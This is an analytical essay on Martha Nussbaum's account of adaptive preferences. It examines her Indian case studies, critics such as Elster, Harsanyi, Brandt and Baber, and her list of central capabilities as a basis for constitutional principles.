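# Martha Nussbaum on adaptive preferences, happy slaves and the capabilities list

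## The problem Nussbaum posed and the women she interviewed in India

An adaptive preference is one that a person has adjusted to the options or way of life she knows. The idea matters to political philosophy because many theories of social choice start from what people want, and people who have lived with deprivation or subordination often want very little. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the problem central to her version of the capabilities approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen pioneered the approach, and Nussbaum began working with him on it in 1986.

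In the second chapter of *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum asks when existing preferences are a good guide to the principles that a country writes into its constitution, and when citizens may set some of those preferences aside in the name of justice. Nussbaum (2001) addresses the same question in a shorter article with the same title as the chapter, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, which appeared in a symposium on Sen's philosophy in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*. The chapter is part of a book-length defence of the capabilities approach.

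Nussbaum deliberately limits her argument to constitutional principles. She allows that preferences may have a valuable role in other choices, and she criticizes economists who generalize about social choice without exempting constitutions. She also expects the political objection that feminists have no right to tell real women what is good for them. Her first reply is that liberals as well as Marx have held that circumstances can deform what people want. She cites Adam Smith on greed, Kant on the habit of treating other people as means, John Stuart Mill on the sexes and John Rawls on unjust background conditions.

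### Preferences, capabilities and two extreme views

Economists use the word "preference" in two ways, and the difference matters for Nussbaum's own cases. For Paul Samuelson, a preference is whatever a person's choice reveals, so a wife who stays with a violent husband prefers to stay. Gary Becker and Sen treat a preference as a psychological state that helps explain the choice, so the same wife may stay while wanting very much to leave. Nussbaum finds the second usage more promising, though still too crude for the variety of human desires and emotions.

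Nussbaum objects to adaptive preferences only when people give up something central that they have a right to have, as when a malnourished woman asks for no more food. She isn't troubled when a child stops wishing to fly like a bird, since the child is probably better off, or by having given up her own wish to be the best opera singer in the world. The social theorist Jon Elster, who compared adaptation to the fox that calls unreachable grapes sour, distrusted it much more broadly.

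Nussbaum places her position between two extremes. Subjective welfarism is the view that all existing preferences count equally and that social choice should aggregate them. If a brick carrier accepts a lower wage than men get, her preferences give a subjective welfarist no reason to change it. The other extreme, platonism (which Nussbaum spells with a small p because Plato may not have held it), is the view that what people desire plays no part in justifying what is good. A platonist would call clean water good for a village whatever the villagers thought of it. Nussbaum wants to keep the decent motive she sees in each view, respect for persons in welfarism and concern for justice in platonism.

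Her alternative depends on the difference between a functioning and a capability. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as eating well. A capability is the real opportunity for it. Someone who fasts with plenty of food at home has the capability to eat well but doesn't use it, while a starving person lacks it. In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to the same book, Nussbaum makes capability the political goal and asks governments to bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each central capability on a list.

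### The willing slave

Some writers discuss the problem through the figure of the "happy slave", a phrase Nussbaum does not use in her chapter. Burns (2016) uses it when discussing Sen in *'Happy slaves'?*, and stresses Sen's debt to Mary Wollstonecraft and Mill. Burns writes of the "happy or contented" slave, and "contented" is worth keeping because Sen has suggested that happiness and contentment differ, and none of the women in Nussbaum's Indian cases seems to have been happy with what she put up with.

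The closest thing to a happy slave in Nussbaum's work comes from Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill compares men and women to lords and vassals, each used to their place, but says that lords kept their power by force, whereas men want the woman nearest to them to be "not a forced slave but a willing one". Men therefore used the whole force of education to bring girls up to believe that submission was their ideal of character. Mill thought this training also shaped sexual desire, so that men find submissiveness erotic and women think it essential to being desired. On this account, men created the woman's preference and benefit from it, which is a reason to distrust the preference however content she is.

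Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, wrote from a British prison that the British had treated India as a country house, with themselves as the gentry and Indians in the servants' hall. Most Indians, he wrote, accepted this as the natural order and hoped at most for promotion, one at a time, to the upper rooms. "The slave began to think as a slave," he concluded. Nussbaum quotes him to rebut the charge that talk of adaptive preferences is colonial condescension, since he was a leader of the colonised who used the idea against the coloniser. This is a good reply to the claim that the idea itself is colonial, but it does less to defend her own use of it. Nehru wrote "we", about a group he belonged to, and a visiting philosopher who says something similar about an Indian brick worker does not have his standing.

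In Sen's version, which does not require a master, the central case is a woman who does not desire some basic good because she has long gone without it or because others have told her that it is not for people like her. In a passage that Nussbaum quotes, on a 1944 survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta, he argues that "quiet acceptance of deprivation" changes how much dissatisfaction people feel, and that utilitarians then endorse the distorted total. Elsewhere he says that a person's failure to get the nourishment she needs matters in itself, not only because she minds it.

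### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

Vasanti was in her early thirties when Nussbaum met her in Ahmedabad, a textile city in Gujarat, at the offices of the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), which runs a union, a bank and education programmes for women in informal work. Her husband gambled and drank away the household money. When it ran out, he had a vasectomy to collect the local government's payment for the operation, which left her without children. He became violent, and she eventually went back to her own family, slept on the floor of her brothers' shop and earned a little by making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. Her brothers lent her money for a machine that rolls sari edges, and she repaid them with a loan from SEWA. By the time of the interview, she earned 500 rupees a month and had two savings accounts. She and her friend Kokila also spent much of their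 time helping battered women report their cases to the police.

According to Nussbaum, Vasanti hated her husband's violence but did not see it as a violation of her rights. She thought abuse was painful and bad, but part of a married woman's lot. Nussbaum hesitates over the word "preference", writing of a "preference (if that's what we should call it)" to put up with abuse. Her hesitation seems to merit more attention than she gives it, because Vasanti had reasons to stay. Before her husband's vasectomy she thought she might still have children, and she was terrified about how she would survive if she left, so she preferred the marriage she had only in Samuelson's sense.

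Jayamma was in her middle sixties and had recently retired when Nussbaum visited her hut in a squatters' colony in Trivandrum, in the southern state of Kerala. For about forty-five years she had carried bricks to a kiln on her head, twenty at a time and 500 to 700 a day, and she never earned more than five rupees a day. Men also carried bricks for a while, but then moved up to moulding bricks and loading the kiln, which was lighter work for up to twice the pay. Women were never allowed to learn those jobs. At home Jayamma did all the housework and largely supported the children, while her husband spent most of his income on tobacco, drink and meals out.

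According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not protest against either arrangement. She knew this was how things were and would be, and she wasted no energy wishing for anything else. Nussbaum concludes that she had no concept of herself as a person with rights and no sense that she was being wronged. But Jayamma was not meek. She had a history of fierce quarrels with her children and neighbours, and she refused to go into domestic service after the kiln, partly because it would ally her with "a class that is your enemy".

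In a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this. They did not consider their conditions unsanitary or themselves malnourished, and they did not think it bad that they had no electricity, teachers or buses, since they had never known anything else. After the programme, they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered immediately, as if in chorus: "We are cleaner now." A lack of information explains much of this case. A woman who does not know that she is malnourished holds a false belief that a health worker can correct without any theory of justice.

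Nussbaum orders the cases by two stages of awareness. A woman first comes to see that her situation is bad, and then that she has a right as a citizen to a better one. Nussbaum thinks both stages are only implicit in Sen's analysis.

| Case | "My situation is bad" | "I have a right to better" |
|---|---|---|
| Vasanti | She believed this about the violence all along | She learned it over the years and now teaches it to other women |
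| Jayamma | She did not believe it about the kiln or her husband's spending | She did not believe it about either, though she later learned to make demands on the health system and the government |
| Women near Mahabubnagar | They came to believe it through the government programme | They began to protest to the local government after the programme |

Jayamma's place in this scheme is uncertain because Nussbaum describes her attitude to her work in two ways. In the chapter, Nussbaum writes that Jayamma "didn't think the division of labor at the brick kiln bad". In the introduction, she writes of the same job that Jayamma "feels she has a bad deal" but sees no way of changing it. Both statements can be true if Jayamma changed her mind after she stopped work, but Nussbaum does not say that she did. If the introduction is right about her working years, Jayamma had already reached the first stage,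 and her acceptance was closer to resignation.

### How much the interviews can support

In *Nussbaum’s Capabilities Approach in Perspective*, Gasper (2003), a development scholar quite sympathetic to Nussbaum's project, notes that her field visits to India in 1997 and 1998 lasted a few weeks each. He calls the cases of Vasanti and Jayamma "rather thin in number (two) and depth" for her purposes, and suspects that each came from a single meeting through an interpreter. He also credits her for going, since philosophers mostly have to rely on other people's fieldwork.

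The thin evidence matters most for Jayamma, because the dispute about her concerns what she thought, and Nussbaum says that she "doesn't seem interested in talking". Timing is a difficulty in all three cases. Vasanti described her marriage after she had left it, in a SEWA office and beside a friend who was a community organiser. She may have learned there to tell her life as a passage from pain to strength, which could have affected how she described her earlier thoughts even if her story was true. The women near Mahabubnagar spoke to Nussbaum after the programme had taught them what was wrong with their conditions, and Nussbaum gives no record of what they said before it.

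Nussbaum concedes much of this. She writes, "I am not an empirical social scientist," and uses the two lives to illustrate and focus a philosophical argument. She also grants that stories from women's self-help groups give the subject an optimistic slant. To serve as illustrations, the cases only have to be possible and recognisable, and they are. But she also uses them to explain what an adaptive preference is. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum’s Adaptive Preferences*, points out that Nussbaum never gives a principled account of when a preference counts as adaptive and relies on intuitive examples, including the Andhra Pradesh women. Terlazzo finds that in these examples unjust deprivation has caused people not to want something on Nussbaum's list. That cause is hard to establish from a short conversation. A handful of interviews also could not support a claim about frequency,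 such as Nussbaum's remark that "many many women all over the world" still lack the idea that abuse violates their rights.

The researcher Leela Gulati also studied Jayamma, and gave her a chapter in *Profiles in Female Poverty* (1981), a study of five poor working women in Kerala, while Jayamma was still carrying bricks. In 1997 Leela and Mitu Gulati published a follow-up article about Jayamma. Leela Gulati also introduced Nussbaum to Jayamma and translated for Nussbaum. She had known the family for some sixteen years, so a gross misunderstanding is unlikely, but her role also means that the two accounts are not fully independent.

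Nussbaum draws on Gulati mainly for the economics of poor households. For example, the one family in the Trivandrum study that gave girls an equal education had two daughters and no sons. Nussbaum cites no source for what Jayamma felt about her wages. Gulati found that poor women in Kerala estimated the cost of a meal they had eaten much more accurately than men did, so Jayamma presumably had a fair idea of what her husband's meals out cost the family. This counts a little against the picture of a woman who did not notice her position.

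### Acceptance, bargaining and concealment

Several feminist scholars would read Jayamma's silence differently. The economist Bina Agarwal, in *A Field of One's Own* (1994), discussed evidence of everyday covert resistance by women in South Asia. She later argued against Sen that women may comply with unequal arrangements because they have few alternatives rather than because they fail to see their own interests. The philosopher Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), argued similarly that veiled women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi disliked some parts of seclusion, valued others, and bargained within limits they had not set.

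Serene Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preference but denies that people with such preferences lack agency. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she wants public institutions to intervene through a deliberative process that aims at the women's own deeply held desires for flourishing. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, goes further and defends preference utilitarianism itself.

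Jayamma's working life fits the bargaining reading fairly well. Nussbaum reports that women held on to kiln work because it was regular, unlike farming and construction, and because they could take their children along. The workers had no union, so a woman who complained about promotion would have risked a job she had good reason to keep. Complaining at home may have offered her just as little. Crooked Timber's *Some Thoughts About Women’s Empowerment* (2018) describes a pattern in which women's income leads men to spend more on themselves and contribute less to the household, so the women's bargaining position does not improve. To a visitor, a woman who stays silent for these reasons would look the same as one who sees nothing wrong.

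Nussbaum cites Agarwal's evidence herself, and observes that what women say in the presence of oppression often differs from what they tell people they trust. This is partly why she wants to consult women only where nobody intimidates them. She can also reply that a sensible choice among bad options doesn't make the options any better, and that a capability standard measures options. Whichever reading is correct, a government would be wrong to take Jayamma's silence for satisfaction.

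This last reply limits what Jayamma's case can show, though. If she privately wanted equal pay, a welfarist who treats preferences as states of mind, and asks her somewhere safe, will count that want. Her case would then be evidence against inferring preferences from behaviour, but not against basing principles on preferences. To show that preferences are a poor basis for principles, Nussbaum needs people who really lack the want. Vasanti is not one of them, at least where the violence is concerned. The women near Mahabubnagar are the best candidates, since it is hard to see whom they were bargaining with or what they gained by not noticing that they were malnourished. Even there, the government programme may have brought officials who would listen as well as new ideas, and villagers may start to ask for water once asking seems worth the effort.

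Concealment and adaptation may also be hard to separate. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) treats deceit as a way of life that blurs the boundary between rational choice and rationalization. Similarly, the wife who narrates Rabindranath Tagore's story "Letter from a Wife", which Nussbaum uses as an epigraph, says it rarely occurred to her that being neglected was painful. She adds that a woman who cannot change the rules may suffer less if she never feels their injustice. Someone in that position may no longer know which wishes she gave up and which she only stopped voicing, and an interviewer has little chance of telling them apart.

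## The argument against preference and informed-desire accounts

A welfarist can correct people's preferences before counting them, and so need not take Jayamma's silence at face value. Most economists who have considered the question propose some correction. Nussbaum names only Milton Friedman and the American jurist Robert Bork as genuine subjective welfarists. She argues that the others' corrections either fail to produce the results their proponents want or bring in values that do not come from anyone's preferences.

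The mildest way to correct preferences is to supply missing facts. The economist Christopher Bliss, who otherwise measures people's standard of living by their own preferences, allows that an expert may know better than the inhabitants of a poor country how unhealthy they are. This correction is enough to handle the case of the malnourished women near Mahabubnagar, at least where their health is concerned. Informed-desire accounts correct preferences much more extensively, by counting the ones people would have with full information and careful reasoning.

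### Harsanyi's true preferences and Brandt's therapy

The economist John Harsanyi set out such an account in an essay in the 1982 volume *Utilitarianism and Beyond*. He held that what is good for a person depends in the end only on that person's own wants, a principle he called preference autonomy. But he thought it absurd that we should have as much obligation to satisfy people's unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. He therefore separated manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on mistakes, from true preferences. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

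Harsanyi did not describe this state of mind further. Vasanti was presumably not in it, since she was terrified of what would happen if she left her husband. Nussbaum points out that if the state requires freedom from fear, the absence of hierarchy and a sense of one's own worth, Harsanyi's view is far from ordinary welfarism.

Harsanyi moved further still when he excluded some true preferences from social utility, among them sadism, envy, resentment and malice. His definition of true preferences gives him no way to do this, because a sadist can be well informed and reason carefully. He appealed instead to a moral community founded on goodwill, in which the hostile part of someone's personality has no claim to be considered. Nussbaum sees a Kantian idea of respect for persons here, and she seems to be right, because the exclusion depends on what people owe one another, whatever they want.

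The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out of his account. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed a process of "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person reflects repeatedly on the available facts. The process may not rely on anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards or punishments, or artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and a society's basic principles are those that fully rational people would support. Brandt expected the process to remove four kinds of mistake.

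| Mistake | What Brandt had in mind | Nussbaum's response |
|---|---|---|
| Desires that depend on false beliefs | Errors of fact, but not of value | She has no quarrel with this correction |
| Generalising from untypical examples | A wider range of examples puts this right | She finds this straightforward |
| Attitudes that come from a culture and that experience alone would not produce | Aversion to collecting garbage, or to marrying someone of another race, religion or nationality | The same test would remove an aversion to cruelty or a love of free speech |
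| Desires that early deprivation has exaggerated | A wealthy man who grew up poor in the Depression, and still eats stale bread to save for old age | Nobody can say when a desire is exaggerated without a view of how strong it should be |

Some of Brandt's judgments reflect his own values. In an article on suicide, he judged it irrational to kill oneself for love, since a vigorous plan of action offers a good chance of meeting someone else one likes at least as well. Nussbaum answers, "Well, perhaps", and calls this a moral position presented as value-free science.

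### Is Jayamma making a mistake?

Suppose that Jayamma did approve of the wages at the kiln, though the interview doesn't establish this. On Harsanyi's account, someone would first give her the facts: what the men earn, how heavy each job is, whether women elsewhere mould bricks, and whether any law entitles her to the same chance. She might then withdraw her approval. If she thinks that women can't learn to mould bricks, a demonstration would correct this false belief. Careful reasoning would also stop her from inferring that the arrangement must continue because it has always existed.

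But she might know all this and still think women ought to earn less because they are women. She would then have made no error of fact or logic. Harsanyi could reply that a lifetime at the kiln has put her in the wrong state of mind. But it is unclear why being used to inequality should disqualify her judgment if being used to equality does not disqualify other people's, unless we already know that equality is better.

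Brandt's rule about culturally transmitted attitudes looks more promising, since Jayamma must have learned her view of women's work from other people. But most people also learn from others that women deserve equal pay, so his treatment might weaken that conviction as well. His rule about early deprivation covers desires that have become too strong. Jayamma's desire for fair wages is, if anything, too weak, and calling it too weak assumes she has reason to want more.

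Brandt therefore has to add a value, namely that women are entitled to equal pay and an equal chance at the better jobs. It may still be true that almost everyone in Jayamma's position would come to want equal pay after his therapy. If so, he would reach the right answer without adding anything. But Nussbaum doubts that anyone could work out what people would want under such conditions without a normative theory to guide them. Nobody has tried the therapy on brick carriers, and a guarantee of equal pay would be insecure if it depended on the result.

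This objection is strong against Brandt's claim to have found a value-free method, but weaker against a defender of informed desire who admits that a fair procedure contains values. A rule against intimidating a woman while she makes up her mind expresses a value about how people should choose, but leaves open what she will choose.

### What the SEWA videos teach

Nussbaum tests this kind of defence with the videos that poor women in SEWA make for one another. Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor who made some of them, said in 1992 that women who see others like themselves as health workers gain the confidence to learn such work too. Nussbaum agrees that the films help viewers choose well. But she thinks nobody would call it progress if they taught women to hide indoors all day or to believe that they were made for abuse, as violent pornography can. Both kinds of film change what women want,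 and she doubts that any purely formal test could tell the good change from the bad one.

A welfarist could appeal to truth to explain why some changes in preference are improvements. Datania's films accurately show viewers what women like them can do, whereas the idea that women were made for abuse is false. This handles Nussbaum's example but fails with a slightly different one. A film could accurately show that men harass women who go out to work, and it could persuade its viewers to stay at home. The viewers might reason well from what they saw, yet few people would say that their preferences had improved.

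Nussbaum finds a similar difficulty in the 1992 Nobel address of Gary Becker, the Chicago economist. Becker observed that women and minorities often invest too little in their own education because they grow up believing that they can't do certain things. Employers and teachers who expect less of them help make the expectation come true. By then the low expectation may be partly accurate, so correcting false beliefs would not remove it.

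### Preferences about other people

Some conflicts remain even when everyone is well informed. Nussbaum cites Sen's 1970 proof that a preference-based theory has difficulty accommodating liberal rights. Sen imagined two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd reads it. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

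If each man decides about his own reading, then "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it", and "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so respecting unanimous preferences means ranking them that way too. The social ranking is then circular, so no option is best. Neither man has made a mistake, so information and therapy would not help. To protect liberty, a theory must sometimes overrule a preference that everyone shares, or discount preferences about what other people do. A husband's wish that his wife stay at home is a preference of this kind, and he may hold it without the malice or sadism that Harsanyi would exclude.

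### Procedure, adaptation and institutions

Nussbaum gives four arguments for abandoning welfarism in the choice of basic principles. One, the argument from appropriate procedure, is that the best procedural theories have already abandoned it. John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and Jean Hampton derive principles from fair procedures, but they deliberately build ethical ideas into those procedures. Hampton's test for exploitation in close relationships, for example, assumes that people have equal worth and legitimate interests.

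Nussbaum doubts that a thinner procedure would be enough, and uses Tagore's story "Haimanti" (1913) to explain why. A young husband loves his wife, respects her mind and sees that his family's cruelty is destroying her health. He could take her away, but his father shouts at him, he does nothing, and she dies. The husband is well informed and examines his motives very honestly, but he concludes that the tradition he obeyed is as much a part of him as his love. On Nussbaum's reading, he treats both his wife and himself as pawns of forces too big to resist. She finds his own later view, that he simply is his habits, more plausible than the objection that his grief shows what he truly preferred.

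The argument from adaptation begins with Jon Elster's 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, in which he asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice when people tend to adjust their wants to what they can get. For a utilitarian, the fox in the fable loses no welfare when he is kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* describes two difficulties with this view. If people adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so a government could not use the theory to choose between policies. And satisfying an adapted preference does not seem good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

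Elster defined adaptive preferences narrowly, as preferences brought into line with a person's options by a causal process she neither controls nor notices. He distinguished this process from learning, which is hard to reverse, and from deliberate efforts to shape one's own character. He also distinguished it from manipulation by others and from wishful thinking, which changes how someone sees her situation but not what she wants. He objected to adaptive preferences because they are not autonomous.

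Nussbaum replies with the example of a short adult who once dreamed of being a basketball star and has stopped wanting it. He changed his preference to match what he could achieve, so he fits Elster's description. Yet he is probably better off, and few people would encourage him to keep the dream. (She makes an exception for Muggsy Bogues, who was very short and played superbly for the Charlotte Hornets.) Elster had feudalism in mind, under which people did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that the serf's case is different because people have a right to equality but not to basketball stardom. Elster needs a theory of justice and central goods to make this distinction, and he doesn't supply one.

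Her example shows that adaptation alone is not a defect. It does not quite show that only a theory of goods can explain the difference, since a critic could look at how the preference changed. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Breakey separates several processes that are often called "adaptive". The fox is irrational because he acquires a belief about the grapes without evidence. Someone who gives up a hopeless desire because it only makes her unhappy need not believe anything false. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans who recommended it. In resignation, the person still has the desire but has learned that her wishes count for nothing.

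On this scheme, the short adult is a sensible Hellenist, and we can defend him without a list of central goods. Jayamma may be resigned, which is bad in itself. Nussbaum still needs her theory of goods to explain what is wrong when a woman sensibly stops wanting the vote because she will never get it. She has no false belief and may well be happier, but that doesn't make a constitution that denies her the vote any better.

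Nussbaum's argument from institutions bears most directly on constitutions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites studies of the endowment effect, in which people value an item more when they own it than when they could buy it. Laws determine who owns what, and so help to create these preferences. Harsanyi and Brandt want to use preferences to choose basic institutions, but a preference is poor evidence in favour of the institutions that produced it. Such a preference is not necessarily mistaken, since a just constitution would also shape what its citizens want. The difficulty extends beyond welfarism, because institutions presumably also shape philosophers' judgments about what is good.

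### The contented slave

The argument from intrinsic worth is that a lack of nourishment, liberty or equality matters in itself, even if the person does not mind. Nussbaum adds that if someone could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living, this would not settle what is right. The hardest case for her is a slave who knows how free people live, has thought about it carefully, fears nobody, and turns down a real offer of freedom and a livelihood. His preference for slavery meets Harsanyi's conditions, is not malicious, and would survive Brandt's therapy.

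Real cases are hard to find. Baber discusses the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in a Stockholm vault in 1973. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and she later said that a person's values change in such a situation. Baber accepts this as a true but rare change of preference. But Ehnmark was a captive when she made her request, so she was hardly in the state of mind that Harsanyi required.

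Much depends on whether the man can still accept freedom later. If he can leave at any time, he has the capability to live freely and chooses not to use it. Nussbaum's state would have no reason to make him leave, and "slave" no longer quite describes him. If his refusal is permanently binding, the state would have to hold him to it even if he later changed his mind. The jurist Richard Posner long defended a preference-based view of law but came to think that it protected basic liberties too poorly. He listed the enforcement of self-enslavement contracts among its apparent implications. A constitution can bar the enforcement of these contracts without denying that the man is content.

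In a more difficult version, a whole class of contented slaves has no legal right to leave and will never want one. A welfarist could still ban slavery because officials cannot reliably tell contented slaves from frightened ones, but the ban would be for the sake of the frightened. Nussbaum would ban it for the sake of the contented slaves too, since they lack something important whether or not they miss it. Most readers will probably agree with her, but she relies on an intuition and has little to say to someone who doesn't share it.

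### Baber, Dorsey and Bruckner

H. E. Baber's defence of preference utilitarianism depends on separating preference from desire. She takes Nussbaum to understand desire as a felt craving, which people can extinguish when it only frustrates them. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after deliberation and with all the relevant information. Baber compares herself to a dieter who no longer craves cheese but would eat it if it weren't fattening. She likewise ranks the options of the women Nussbaum describes by what they would choose, not by what they crave.

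| | Jayamma | Vasanti |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A better job and no frustration | A home and no beatings |
| Middle | The present job and no frustration | A home and occasional beatings |
| Worst | The present job and frustration | No home and no beatings |

Each woman took the middle option because she had good reason to think the best one was out of reach. Vasanti turned out to be wrong, since her family took her back. On Baber's account, the women near Mahabubnagar did not change their preferences either. They learned what was available and decided it was worth agitating for. All these women are badly off because they can't get what they prefer, so a preference utilitarian has every reason to criticise the institutions that prevent them from getting it. Baber has also argued that people who do acquire a taste for poor conditions are usually better off when they get what they now like, and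 that any harm lies in the lack of better alternatives.

This is convincing about Vasanti but less so about Jayamma. Baber calls Nussbaum's account of Jayamma's self-conception "highly speculative", but offers no evidence for her own claim that Jayamma would jump at a better job. Baber's account also counts informed preferences, and the information she considers relevant includes knowledge of other moral codes. She suggests that many women who say in surveys that wife-beating is justified are only reporting the local rules, and notes that the share of women in Nigeria who said so fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013. She allows that some women might know the alternatives and still prefer a code that subordinates them. Nussbaum would not let that preference shape a constitution, but Baber's theory of well-being provides no reason to discount it.

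Baber may not need one, because she admits that her theory only ranks how well off people are. It does not say who should get what, and she would add a separate principle of fairness, such as giving priority to the worst off. That principle does not come from anyone's preferences, so her criticism applies mainly to Nussbaum's description of the women and to her claim that preference theories cannot condemn injustice. It does not refute the claim that basic principles also need some other source.

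The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, the reason cannot be that they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are troubling. Nussbaum already concedes much of this with her basketball example, and the rest with her rule for constitutions. Under that rule, a habituated preference to go without an item on her list does not count, while an equally habituated preference to have it does. Since both preferences are habituated, the difference lies in what is preferred. Dorsey's point affects how Nussbaum explains the problem, but not her conclusion about constitutions. Adaptation is still useful to her argument because it helps explain why a government can discount someone's acceptance of low wages without disrespecting that person.

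Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing. His test, as Breakey reports it, is whether the person would endorse the preference if she examined it, however she came to have it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to profit from her talent. She now loves the game, and losing it would harm her. The test is plausible for Amy, but the husband in "Haimanti" might also pass it, and so would the contented slave.

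Bruckner's claim concerns what a person has reason to pursue in her own life, and Nussbaum can accept much of it. Nussbaum's constitution would protect a woman's opportunity to work outside the home and leave her free to stay at home. Similarly, Breakey accepts such preferences as authoritative for the person who has them but is cautious about their role in politics.

But Nussbaum cannot answer all three critics by pointing out that her subject is constitutional principles. She says that the defects that make preferences a bad basis for principles also make them a bad measure of an individual's quality of life, and Baber and Bruckner challenge that claim directly. If Amy is better off for playing tennis, her preference is some evidence about her quality of life, despite its origin.

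## The list of central capabilities and how Nussbaum justifies it

Nussbaum bases a constitution's basic principles on a list of ten central capabilities, rather than on preferences, and holds that every government must secure these capabilities to each citizen. She regards the list as open-ended and has revised it several times. The table summarises the version in *Women and Human Development*, which the ethicist Grace Kao reprints in full in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*. The last column compares it with the version published eleven years later in *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum 2011).

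| Capability | What a citizen must be able to do or have (2000) | Main changes by 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length and not die early | None |
| Bodily health | Have good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter | None |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, child sexual abuse and domestic violence, and have choices about sex and reproduction | No mention of child sexual abuse or of bodily boundaries as "sovereign" |
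| Senses, imagination and thought | Use the senses, think and imagine with the help of an adequate education and with freedom of speech and religion | No mention of the search for life's ultimate meaning |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel gratitude and justified anger, without overwhelming fear or the trauma of abuse or neglect | No mention of abuse or neglect |
| Practical reason | Form a conception of the good and think critically about how to live | Religious observance joins liberty of conscience |
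| Affiliation | Live with others and show concern for them, and have the social bases of self-respect, including protection from discrimination | No mention of compassion, justice or friendship; the passage on dignified work moves to the last item |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and the natural world | None |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation | None |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, and own property and seek work on equal terms with others | Includes the passage on work; no longer says that property rights need "real opportunity" |

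Nussbaum had already made nearly all of these changes in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, an article published soon after the 2000 book. Most are small. Dropping the words "real opportunity", for example, doesn't change the meaning, since a capability is a real opportunity by definition. The removal of compassion, justice and friendship is more interesting. These are virtues, and a list without them is probably easier to accept for people with different ideals of character.

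Nussbaum thinks practical reason and affiliation should be part of every other capability on the list. If a state feeds a woman well but gives her no say over her nutrition, it is looking after her as if she were an infant.

### The threshold, trade-offs and the person who fasts

The threshold is the minimum level of each capability below which a life falls short of human dignity. Nussbaum asks governments to bring everyone above it in all ten areas. She leaves each nation to decide exactly where to set it, and advises a level that is ambitious without being utopian. Some capabilities, such as voting, require equality, because giving women half as many votes as men would insult them. For housing, a decent and ample minimum may be enough. She takes no position on inequalities above the threshold, so a country that reached it might still be unjust.

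A government cannot make up for a shortfall in one capability with more of another, or with money. If Vasanti had been rich and her husband had still beaten her, the state would still have failed her. Welfarists usually allow a large enough gain in one part of life to outweigh a loss in another.

Kao objects that poor countries must be able to set priorities, and cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who finds it absurd to worry about people's relationship to nature when they are starving. Nussbaum accepts that a government may have to put some capabilities first for a time, but holds that it still wrongs the people who go without the others. For example, poor parents in Gujarat may keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages to survive. She calls this a tragic choice, meaning that every option wrongs someone, even if one is clearly better. The government should then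 look for a policy that removes the choice. Kerala did this with flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the wages the children lost.

Nussbaum's goal is capability, not functioning. A government that makes food available therefore helps people who are starving without forcing people who are fasting to eat. People can also support rights they would never use. Nussbaum points out that the American Amish endorse the right to vote even though they think it wrong to take part in politics. Compulsory voting would violate their faith. She makes an exception for children, whom a government may require to attend school so that they have real choices as adults.

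The list consists of what Nussbaum calls combined capabilities. These include internal capabilities, such as skills, health and confidence, together with the social conditions for using them. Being allowed to do something is therefore not enough to give a person the capability to do it. If the owner of Jayamma's kiln had simply allowed women to mould bricks, Jayamma would still have lacked the capability, because nobody had taught her how.

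### Which preferences count

Under Nussbaum's rule for choosing basic principles, a habitual preference counts if it is for a listed capability and not if it is against one. The rule depends on what a person prefers, not on how she came to prefer it. A government therefore does not need to know whether Jayamma saw nothing wrong with her wages, was resigned to them, or kept quiet for fear of losing her job, which Nussbaum could not settle from her interviews. Whatever the reason, the constitution would give her the same right to seek work on equal terms with men, and she could still choose to go on carrying bricks. Vasanti's willingness to put up with a violent husband does not count against a guarantee of bodily integrity, and her wish for the violence to stop counts in favour of it. The guarantee entitles her to protection but does not force her to end the marriage.

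The rule discounts a willing slave's preference for slavery, as it discounts Jayamma's acceptance of low pay, but the slave also may not act on his preference. In 2011 Nussbaum wrote that virtually everyone who uses the approach would prohibit slavery, "even if favored by a majority, and even if by voluntary contract".

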